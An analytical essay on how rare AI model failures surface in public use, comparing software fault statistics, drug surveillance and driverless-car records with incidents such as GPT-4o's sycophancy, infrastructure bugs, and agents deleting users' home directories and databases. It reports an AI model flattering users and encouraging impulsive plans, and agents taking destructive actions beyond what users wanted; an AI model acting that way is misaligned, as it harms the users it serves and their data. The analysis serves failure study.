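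Brady and colleagues show that when a program is tested through ordinary use, a part that seldom runs contributes as much to the total failure rate as one that runs constantly, because it has also had less testing. Suppose that speakers of one language send 99 messages for every message from speakers of another, and that each language has its own failure modes with the same spread of rates. After long use, both groups encounter the same number of new failures per day, so the smaller group's rate per message is 99 times as high. Failures common to both languages narrow this gap, because fixing a failure found by the larger group also helps the smaller one.

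A staged release has the same problem when early users differ from later ones. Bishop shows the field record of a commercial product called a teleswitch, whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of accumulated use. He suggests the drop may have come when the product moved from field trials to full operation.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer can estimate the chance of an unseen failure without assuming anything about how the rates are spread. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, asked how likely it is that the next animal a naturalist catches belongs to a new species. He credits the central formula to Alan Turing. If n₁ species have appeared exactly once among N animals, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about

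n₁/N

For a language model, we count failure modes instead of species, and uses instead of animals. If 12 failure modes have each appeared exactly once in a million uses, the chance that the next use will show a new one is about 12 in a million, or one in 83,000.

This works because only 12 of the million uses contain a failure mode that is absent from the other 999,999. If the uses came in random order, the latest use was as likely as any other to be one of those 12, so it had a 12 in a million chance of revealing a new failure mode. The next use has almost the same chance.

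The estimate agrees with the 1/t law. When rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the expected number of failure modes seen exactly once is k at every stage, so n₁/N is k/t. If that number were 12, we would expect the next tenfold increase in use to reveal about 28 new failure modes. The count has to come from a period in which the developer recorded failures without repairing them. If each mode is repaired after its first appearance, none can appear twice, and the number seen once is no longer informative.

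Good warns that the formula is more reliable when n₁ is large. By chance alone, a count of 12 could easily have been eight or 16, which would give estimates of one in 125,000 or one in 62,500. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) examines much smaller samples. In one example, a language model answers the same question 15 times with six different meanings, three of which occur once. The estimated chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%, close to the assumed true value of 21%. If two or four meanings had occurred once instead of three, the estimate would have been 13% or 27%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no method can estimate this chance accurately for every possible distribution, even with an unlimited sample.

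Forecasting how many new failure modes will appear is harder still. If n₂ modes have appeared twice, n₃ three times and so on, then an extension of the formula by Good and Toulmin predicts that another s · N uses will reveal

s·n₁ − s²·n₂ + s³·n₃ − …

new ones. With counts of 12, 6, 4, 3 and so on, which an even spread would produce on average, the forecast for a second million uses is 12 − 6 + 4 − 3 + …, or about eight. For ten million further uses, the first three terms are 120, −600 and 4,000, so small errors in the counts swamp the answer. Vipulanandan and colleagues describe the method as good up to a doubling of the sample and potentially unstable after that. A million test messages could thus support a forecast for the next million, but not for the 2.6 billion that might follow on the first day of public use.

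A record without any failures gives an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) avoids this problem in software testing by counting other things as species, such as each branch of the program that an input reaches. An error would also be a new species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding an error. This limit applies only to errors that the fuzzer's inputs can trigger.

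An estimate of unseen failures likewise applies only to the group of users it came from. A naturalist who traps moths in one wood can estimate the chance that the next moth from that wood will be new to him, but learns little about the moths on a distant mountain. In the example with 1,000 failure modes, an employee who works in one of the contexts meets its failure about 20 times in 2,000 messages. None of the 393 modes the staff find would appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message reveals a new failure would be zero. That estimate is right for the same employees but far too low for the public.

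Counting people instead of messages corrects part of the error. About 303 of the failure modes would affect exactly one employee. Dividing 303 by the 5,000 employees gives 6%, which matches, to the nearest percentage point, the true chance that one more person sending 2,000 messages would encounter an unseen failure. But this works only because the example treats the employees as a random sample of all users. If they were mostly programmers, the 6% would apply to the next programmer rather than to the next user in general.

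A developer could also estimate how likely each group of users is to reveal a new failure, and look hardest where that chance is highest. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes an algorithm for searching several sources that makes this kind of estimate for each source at every step. Applied to users, it might direct reviewers to conversations in Kazakh, for example, if those were still producing many failures that had appeared only once.

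### Users who look for failures

All these calculations ignore that some users try to make the model fail. These users do it out of curiosity, for research or for gain, and a few do it for the rewards that companies offer for reported bugs. If their attempts are 100 times as likely as ordinary messages to trigger a certain failure, then 1,000 of them sending 100 messages each are about as likely to trigger it as ten million ordinary messages.

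Users also tell one another what works. Böhme and Falk's experiments with fuzzers offer a rough comparison. Some fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of a program and then try variations on it. When 32 of these shared their useful inputs, they covered far more of the program together than 32 that didn't share them, which did little better than fuzzers that made no use of earlier results. People who post a trick on a forum similarly let others try variations on it. But a fuzzer gets an automatic signal whenever it reaches new code, whereas a user sees only the model's answer and may not know that he has come close to a failure.

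Security researchers who commented on Böhme and Falk's results thought better search methods would achieve more than extra machines. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that the difficulty of finding a given bug isn't fixed, and that better ways of varying inputs can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. Skilled users might likewise find some failures much sooner than the 1/t law implies.

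However, their activity distorts the estimates. A trick that one person discovers may appear in thousands of conversations within days. The failure it causes then no longer counts as seen once, even though nobody has learned more about the failures still undiscovered. The failure also occurs in a larger share of messages, so the harm can grow after discovery if the developer is slow to respond.

Deliberate probing is also selective. Someone who wants a model to give dangerous instructions may try hundreds of phrasings, but is unlikely to ask for an Excel macro and check whether it deletes the wrong rows. Finding that kind of failure still depends on people who use the model for their own purposes and happen to encounter it.

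## What software, medicines and vehicles show

Software makers, drug regulators and operators of driverless cars have counted failures for years, in some cases both before and after release. We can use their records to compare the arithmetic of rare failures with what happened to customers, patients and passengers.

### Software faults in the field

In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM estimated that a third of the faults in large systems each cause an error only once in about 5,000 years. He wanted to know which of IBM's fixes were worth installing before the faults caused customers any trouble. He assumed that each fault causes errors at random at its own average rate, and estimated how these rates were distributed in several IBM products.

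The table groups his estimates for one product. The last column weights each group of faults by how often they strike.

| How often one fault affects a single customer | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5 years, or more often | 2% | 66% |
| Once in 16 to 50 years | 7% | 22% |
| Once in 160 to 500 years | 28% | 10% |
| Once in 1,600 to 5,000 years | 63% | 2% |

A team that runs ten copies of the program for a year has about one chance in 500 of meeting a particular fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of use. Ten thousand customers would meet it about twice a year. Most of the faults in this product are therefore revealed only by mass use, which is consistent with the case for learning from public use.

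But those faults cause very little of the trouble. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes comes from removing a small number of high-rate faults, which customers find early in a product's life. *An Empirical Evaluation of System and Regression Testing*, by Gittens, Lutfiyya and colleagues, describes these high-rate faults as the ones that customers keep rediscovering at great cost. For most faults found after a program had run for some hundreds of months in total, Adams thought a typical customer should wait to install the fix until the fault caused a problem, because installing a fix takes work and the fix may itself contain a mistake.

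This weakens the case for mass use if all failures are about equally bad. Adams measured how often faults occur, not how much damage they do. A 5,000-year fault that destroys a customer's records could easily matter more than a five-year fault that prints a page twice.

Testing before release is also a doubtful guide to what customers will find. Gittens and colleagues cite Fenton and Ohlsson, who expected software with more faults found in-house to have more faults in the field as well, but found that it did not. When testers find no faults in part of a program, that part may be sound, or they may have tested it badly. Fenton and Ohlsson cautioned that such results vary from project to project. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of triggers that turned faults into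 failures changed over that time.

### Paying strangers to find flaws

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid report of a security flaw. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied whether new participants find flaws that existing ones miss, using records from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many companies.

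Maillart and colleagues found that the number of rewarded flaws rose as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded flaws. This looks very different from Böhme and Falk's result, in which each new vulnerability took exponentially more machines. Maillart's team attributes its result to differences between people. Each researcher brings particular skills and habits of thought, finds a limited number of flaws with them, and then gets stuck.

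Their data on individual researchers fit this account. Within one programme, a researcher's chance of finding at least a given number of flaws falls by almost three-quarters each time that number doubles. Across all programmes together, it falls by only about half. Someone who has run out of ideas on one product does better by moving to another, so Maillart and colleagues advise companies to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping past winners. They see the results as support for Brady and colleagues, who had recommended using different testers for the same reason.

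However, the evidence is weaker than the exponent suggests. The records list rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If every researcher counted has found at least one flaw, the number of flaws will tend to rise with the number of researchers, whatever the reason. Large, badly written or generous programmes may also attract more people, so having more flaws may be a cause of having more researchers as well as a result. A comparison between programmes can't show what would happen if one company doubled its number of researchers.

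Within bounty programmes, weekly discoveries usually peaked soon after launch and then fell in proportion to about 1/t^0.4, so week 100 would bring about 16% as many as the first week. Under the 1/t law for software testing, it would bring 1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because t is the number of tests in the testing law but the number of weeks in the bounty data, and people come and go during those weeks. Some programmes didn't follow the average pattern. Twitter's, for example, received reports at an almost constant rate.

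Bounty hunters are also experts who search on purpose, so their record says little about the failures that people meet in ordinary use.

### What drug trials miss

By the rule of three, a trial in which 3,000 people take a drug can reliably detect only reactions that affect at least one in 1,000 patients. A reaction that affects one in 10,000 would probably not appear. Trials also often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, some of whom will take the drug later.

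RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, shows that trials can record a harmful reaction without revealing that the vaccine caused it. In its trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. So did one of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. If the vaccine had no effect, chance alone would produce at least five of the six cases among the vaccinated infants about 39% of the time. Because some infants get intussusception anyway, nobody could tell from these cases that the vaccine was causing it.

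The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed the vaccine in August 1998, and doctors gave about 1.5 million doses in the first year. By July 1999, a national database that accepts reports from doctors, manufacturers and parents had received 15 reports of intussusception. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine. Its comparison of affected and healthy infants showed that the risk was concentrated in the two weeks after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the added risk at around one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

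The FDA rarely withdraws a medicine, but it often finds less serious safety problems after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017), in the medical journal JAMA, followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They counted withdrawals, safety communications and new boxed warnings, which are the most serious warnings the FDA puts on a label. Seventy-one of the medicines, or 32%, had at least one such event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments first tested in rodents, cites an older JAMA study in which half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. That study estimated a 20% chance that a drug would receive a new boxed warning or leave the market within 25 years.

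Medicines approved on less evidence might bring more surprises. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that drugs approved through accelerated pathways are 3.5 times as likely to receive boxed warnings later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved in this way from 2011 to 2020. Thirty-six of them, or 69%, had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not directly comparable with Downing's 32%, because most of the actions were ordinary warnings, which Downing did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, had an event of the kinds he counted, though many had also been on the market for less time than his. Fast and slow approvals are also hard to compare because regulators hurry most with drugs for grave illnesses, whose patients are already frail.

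None of these figures measures rare reactions alone. Some safety actions follow from later trials or from effects that take years to develop, and a reaction leads to no action if no doctor connects it with the drug.

Following more patients doesn't guarantee a discovery, either. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies that Korean rules had required after approval. None of the 22 that measured effectiveness found a result significantly different from the earlier trials. Several studies reported no significant new safety information, or side effects consistent with those already known. A follow-up study the size of a trial can only detect side effects about as rare as those the trial could detect, so it may repeat what the trial showed. In contrast, the system that revealed RotaShield's danger could draw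 on data from every vaccinated infant in the country.

### Miles without a driver

Road deaths are so rare per mile that test drives can hardly measure their rate. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

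At the time, companies were proud of much shorter distances. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even ten million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have about a 90% chance of driving that far without a death.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's smallest target. Waymo's published figures compare its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

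| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury result is statistically strong because it is based on about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The result for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. It combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't give a death rate. Even if nobody had died, 271.3 million miles would barely be enough to show that Waymo's cars kill people no more often than the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. The company drives over four million miles a week, and at four million it would need about 41 more years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

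Results for smaller groups of crashes are also uncertain. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected for human drivers, a difference that could easily be chance. In Atlanta, they covered 8.6 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of having none, so a clean record early on in a new city is weak evidence of safety.

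Waymo publishes these comparisons itself, but it takes the crashes from mandatory reports to regulators, and outside researchers can download the data. Its published methods have passed peer review. People leave many crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. The human figures also include drunk and tired drivers, so a careful driver might compare better. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance, and Waymo says that none of the five cities gets much snow. Driving through a Minnesota winter could therefore reveal failures that another billion miles in Phoenix would not.

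### The danger of waiting for rare events

A self-driving car may encounter a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van only once in thousands of trips, and its first mistake can kill her. A company that waits for such events on public roads in order to learn from them puts strangers at risk. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that developers needed other methods.

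One alternative is to recreate dangerous moments in tests. Before releasing a new version, Waymo compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, and later checks that judgement against the crash record. Such a test can repeat the same near miss thousands of times without hurting anyone, but only if someone has already recorded or imagined it.

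Waymo also widens access in steps. In July 2026 it announced driverless rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, initially for employees. In Houston, it served more than 100,000 people from a waiting list between February and August before opening to everyone. These steps limit the number of riders, but pedestrians and other drivers share the road with the cars from the start without having chosen to take part.

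Waiting to release until the evidence is complete also harms people. If Waymo's comparison is right, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more crashes that injured someone. Nobody had that figure when the first driverless cars went on the road. Regulators had to rely on simulations, supervised driving and the company's judgement, and an AI developer is in roughly the same position before a launch.

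### How far the comparison extends to AI models

Exposure is much easier to obtain for AI models than for cars or drugs. In June 2025, ChatGPT received as many messages every two and a half hours as the total number of miles Waymo has driven without a driver. But AI failures are harder to recognise because a wrong answer may look exactly like a right one, whereas a serious crash sets off airbags and brings the police, and a baby with a blocked bowel goes to hospital.

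Medicine also has trained people who assess possible harms before they enter the record. Doctors could recognize intussusception, and investigators could estimate how many infants had received the vaccine and how many would have fallen ill without it. An AI developer can count its messages exactly, but usually doesn't know how many contained a particular trigger. If ten users complain that a model deleted their data, the developer needs to know whether 1,000 people or ten million had asked for something similar. It also needs to distinguish a separate failure mode from the model's ordinary mistakes, a problem that RotaShield's trials failed to solve.

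Drugs also have the advantage of staying the same, so a warning issued in a medicine's tenth year concerns the same substance that patients took in its first. OpenAI replaced its models about every two months during the period it analysed. Among the drugs in Downing's study that had a safety event, the first event typically came after 4.2 years, and at OpenAI's rate about 25 models would be replaced in that time. Waymo's miles also span many versions of its software.

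Adams's customers could each decide whether to install a fix, and many could sensibly ignore the rarest faults. Users of a hosted AI model usually have no such choice, because the developer changes the model for everyone. A correction that helps one user in a million may therefore disrupt the answers everyone else gets. By Adams's reasoning, a developer should be reluctant to retrain a model to fix a rare and harmless failure.

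A new fault can also reach everyone at once. RotaShield spread over months as doctors adopted it, which left time for reports to arrive while most infants were still unvaccinated. A developer that replaces its model for all users overnight has no such period in which early reports can protect later users. It can withdraw the model just as quickly, though, which is not possible with a vaccine dose already given.

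## AI failures that came to light in public use

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the main model behind ChatGPT within about a day, and began to withdraw the replacement three days later. The new model had passed OpenAI's tests, so its failure may have been one that only the public could find. That depends on how common the failure was and whether a larger or better-aimed test would have caught it. The same questions apply to the other failures that developers described in 2025 and 2026.

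### Flattery in GPT-4o

An update to the AI model GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring the answers they write and adjusting the models to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

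Before release, the update did well on prepared tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned malicious users seeking help with something harmful. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one, and those who got it seemed to like it. Some of the staff who talked to the model at length said it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than its testers' impressions and released the update.

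The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

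If each of those 500 million people sent 26 messages a week, as the average user did that July, the updated model may have answered up to about four billion messages by Sunday night. Far fewer would have been enough to reveal the failure. OpenAI gives no failure rate, but a few staff members had sensed the change in ordinary conversation. Even if the model had flattered people in only 1% of its answers, there would have been a 95% chance of finding an example in 300 answers.

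The A/B test almost certainly contained many flattering answers, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. A larger A/B test would have measured their approval more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI had no person or program read a few hundred answers from each version and rate them for flattery. It has since added such a test to its release process and said that behaviour problems can block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

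OpenAI takes a more favourable view of public use, saying that it helps the company spot subtle changes in tone and learn what matters to people. This is partly right, because users could complain in their own words, which a thumbs-up button doesn't allow. OpenAI also says it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where flattery does more harm than in a conversation about a poem. But a few thousand volunteers who wrote comments could have supplied much of this information, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would sometimes let volunteers try new models before release.

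### The goblins

A less harmful habit lasted for months because nobody was tracking how often it occurred. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models began filling their metaphors with goblins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

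By the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, some users were complaining that ChatGPT mentioned goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI looked again and found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. When training this personality, OpenAI had unintentionally given high scores to metaphors with creatures, and these metaphors had spread to answers in other styles.

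OpenAI does not publish the share of responses that contained a goblin. A program that compared word counts between old and new models, separately for each personality, would presumably have found the increase in a modest sample. An unfocused test could easily miss it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that about an hour of simple single questions to OpenAI's models produced no goblins. But OpenAI's staff already knew about the habit when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming agent, and they noticed it immediately.

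### Conversations with people in crisis

Flattery and goblins were common enough for small tests to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) concerns much rarer situations. It estimates how often people show signs of a mental health crisis, or of depending on ChatGPT emotionally:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
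| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, the shares of users would amount to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning.

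These figures measure how often a possible trigger occurs, not how often ChatGPT fails, and it may answer most such messages well. OpenAI does not publish how often it answers them badly. If ChatGPT gave bad answers to 1% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, that would be one in a million of all messages, or about 2,600 a day at the traffic of June 2025. At 10%, it would be about 26,000 a day.

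OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real traffic by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It also tested the old and new models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. In those about psychosis, mania and similar crises, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the 27% does not measure how often ChatGPT had answered people in such a crisis acceptably. The improvement was also larger in the test, where unsatisfactory answers fell by 89%, than in real traffic, where they fell by an estimated 65%.

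About one in 10,000 ordinary messages to ChatGPT shows signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT answers 1% of these badly, a developer would need to test about three million ordinary messages for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer, but only about 300 messages that show these signs. Developers can think to test for this risk without waiting for a user with psychosis to reveal it.

It is harder to imagine how such a person writes, or what happens after hours of conversation. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its models' answers, and the company built a separate test of long conversations from real-world scenarios. OpenAI had thus learned from public use what to put in its tests, though public use was an inefficient way to count the failures.

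The counts are uncertain too. If a program that looks for signs of psychosis wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, it will raise about as many false alarms as there are real cases. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed on whether they were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

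### Faults in the systems around the model

A model can also fail because of the computers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others.

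The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options, and the same prompt could work on one try and fail on the next. Anthropic gives no rate for either fault.

Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. Its test questions had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its practice of trying changes on a small group first had not revealed the faults either. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

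If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, then by the rule of three, 375 test requests have a 95% chance of including at least one that does, provided that they take the same route as customers' requests. But a tester who only looks at the average score will not notice. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of test questions right, and the wrong server lowers this by ten percentage points. The overall score then falls by 0.08 percentage points. A tester would need about two million questions before the change and two million after it for that drop to be twice its standard error. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 150 questions on each.

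The same fault was much rarer on other companies' platforms. On Amazon's Bedrock it affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI fewer than one request in 250,000. A test on Vertex AI would have needed at least 750,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Anthropic could fix the fault there because the company had already found it where it was common.

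OpenAI ran a similar investigation a few weeks later. Users said that Codex had become worse since a new model arrived on 15 September 2025. Tibo and the Codex team (2025) report in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the team's own use nor its main product statistics had shown a problem. The team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact conversation and hardware. It was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

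OpenAI's investigation of problems with Codex found several small causes rather than one large one. One bug made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer, for example from English to Korean, in less than 0.25% of sessions. Any one user would rarely have seen this, but an ordinary test could have caught it. At a rate of exactly 0.25%, 1,200 sessions would have had a 95% chance of including at least one case, and a simple program can look for Korean letters in an English answer. Anthropic had already added a check for unexpected characters after a language fault in its own system.

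Another fault remained after this investigation. In an account with a nearly identical title, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the Codex user Fitch traces it to a security change that OpenAI shipped on 1 October 2025. The change removed settings that tell some programs where to find the shared code they need. Fitch explains that these programs often found other code and ran far more slowly instead of stopping with an error. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. Anyone testing Codex in a project that depended on those settings could have seen the slowdown early on, but no number of tests in other projects would have revealed it.

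Claude Code's users complained in the spring of 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes. One was a deliberate choice to have Claude think less by default, which saved time but displeased users.

The second was a bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Instead it discarded reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The company calls sessions with such a break a corner case, but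 it is not unusual for customers to leave for that long, for example to have lunch, and few automated tests are likely to include an hour's break.

The third change was an instruction to write shorter answers. Anthropic introduced it on 16 April, after weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality, and withdrew it on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic does not say what share of users any of the changes affected. It says users' reports, especially those with examples that engineers could reproduce, let it identify the problems.

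Both companies might also have learned more from their own staff if every employee had used the same product as customers. OpenAI moved its employees to the public setup during the Codex investigation, and Anthropic promised that more of its employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

### Deleted files

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caused rarer and more serious damage. OpenAI released it widely on 9 July 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*. On 13 July the entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote that three days earlier it had deleted his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's files. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) quotes him and a developer who had lost the database behind his live product. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Shumer's agent got the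 location of one folder wrong while cleaning up files.

On 16 July Willison (2026) quoted an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions happened most often when users gave Codex full access to their computers without automatic review of its actions or a sandbox, which limits the files a program can touch. The model would try to make a temporary folder by changing the setting that holds the home directory's location, and then delete the real home directory by mistake.

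OpenAI knew about the general danger before release from its own tests. It reported in the system card, its safety report for the model, that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still at a low rate. Mediafax adds that, in simulated use, the new model more often took actions in a category that includes deleting data without approval. Public use then revealed a specific failure mode and its trigger within about a week of the release.

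OpenAI calls such deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, but the article gives no rate. If there were five deletions in 100,000 sessions with full access, the rate would be one in 20,000, and a developer could expect to see at least one deletion by doing 60,000 test runs on disposable computers. If there were five in ten million, the rate would be one in two million, and the developer would need six million runs. A program can detect a missing home directory more easily than flattery, so the main obstacle to finding these deletions in testing may have been the number of runs needed. The choice of tasks may also have been an obstacle, if OpenAI seldom asked the model to clean up temporary files outside a sandbox.

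### The cases compared

The last column of the table gives what the developer's tests most clearly lacked. Volume means more uses of the same kind, variety means different inputs or circumstances, and measurement means a check that would have detected the failure. The entries are judgements based mostly on the developers' own accounts.

| Failure | Known rate | Time before a first fix | What was missing |
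|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | No figure, but common | 3 days | Measurement |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | No figure, but two-thirds were in 2.5% of responses | About 4 months | Measurement |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, on Anthropic's platform | 0.8% of requests, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days | Measurement |
| Codex switching languages | Under 0.25% of sessions | Not stated | Measurement |
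| Bad answers to people with signs of psychosis or mania | No figure; such signs appear in 0.01% of messages | Not stated | Variety |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, on Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% of requests | Up to 20 days | Volume |
| Claude Code losing its reasoning after a break | No figure | 15 days | Variety |
| Codex removing library settings | No figure | 100 days | Variety |
| Claude Code's instruction to be brief | No figure | 4 days | Measurement |
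| GPT-5.6 deleting home directories | "A handful" of reports | At least a week | Volume or variety |

Only two of the ten cases suggest that a developer needed more uses of the same kind, and in one of them the developer found the fault elsewhere. But the ten cases are a poor sample of the failures that the public finds. Developers publish few detailed accounts of failures, and Anthropic says that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. Developers are most likely to write an account when many customers are angry, so the published cases tend to be common failures. Anthropic mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests in a notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September 2025, and it gave the figure of 0.8% eight days later. A failure that occurs once in a hundred million messages would best support the case for public use, but it would probably upset too few people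 for anyone to write about it at length.

The table also leaves out failures that developers caught before release and incidents during internal use, so it can't show how often testing works. Half of the cases concern programming agents, whose users are more likely to diagnose a fault and post steps to reproduce it than, for example, a pharmacist who gets a bad answer in Burmese.

Public incident databases fill some of the gaps but depend on what the press covers. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, has a summary that mentions complaints by "multiple developers" but gives no rate. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 gigabytes when Claude deleted his home directory while testing a script meant to prevent such accidents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home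 directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives his account but no rate, so we cannot tell whether other users have had the same failure or this was an isolated mistake.

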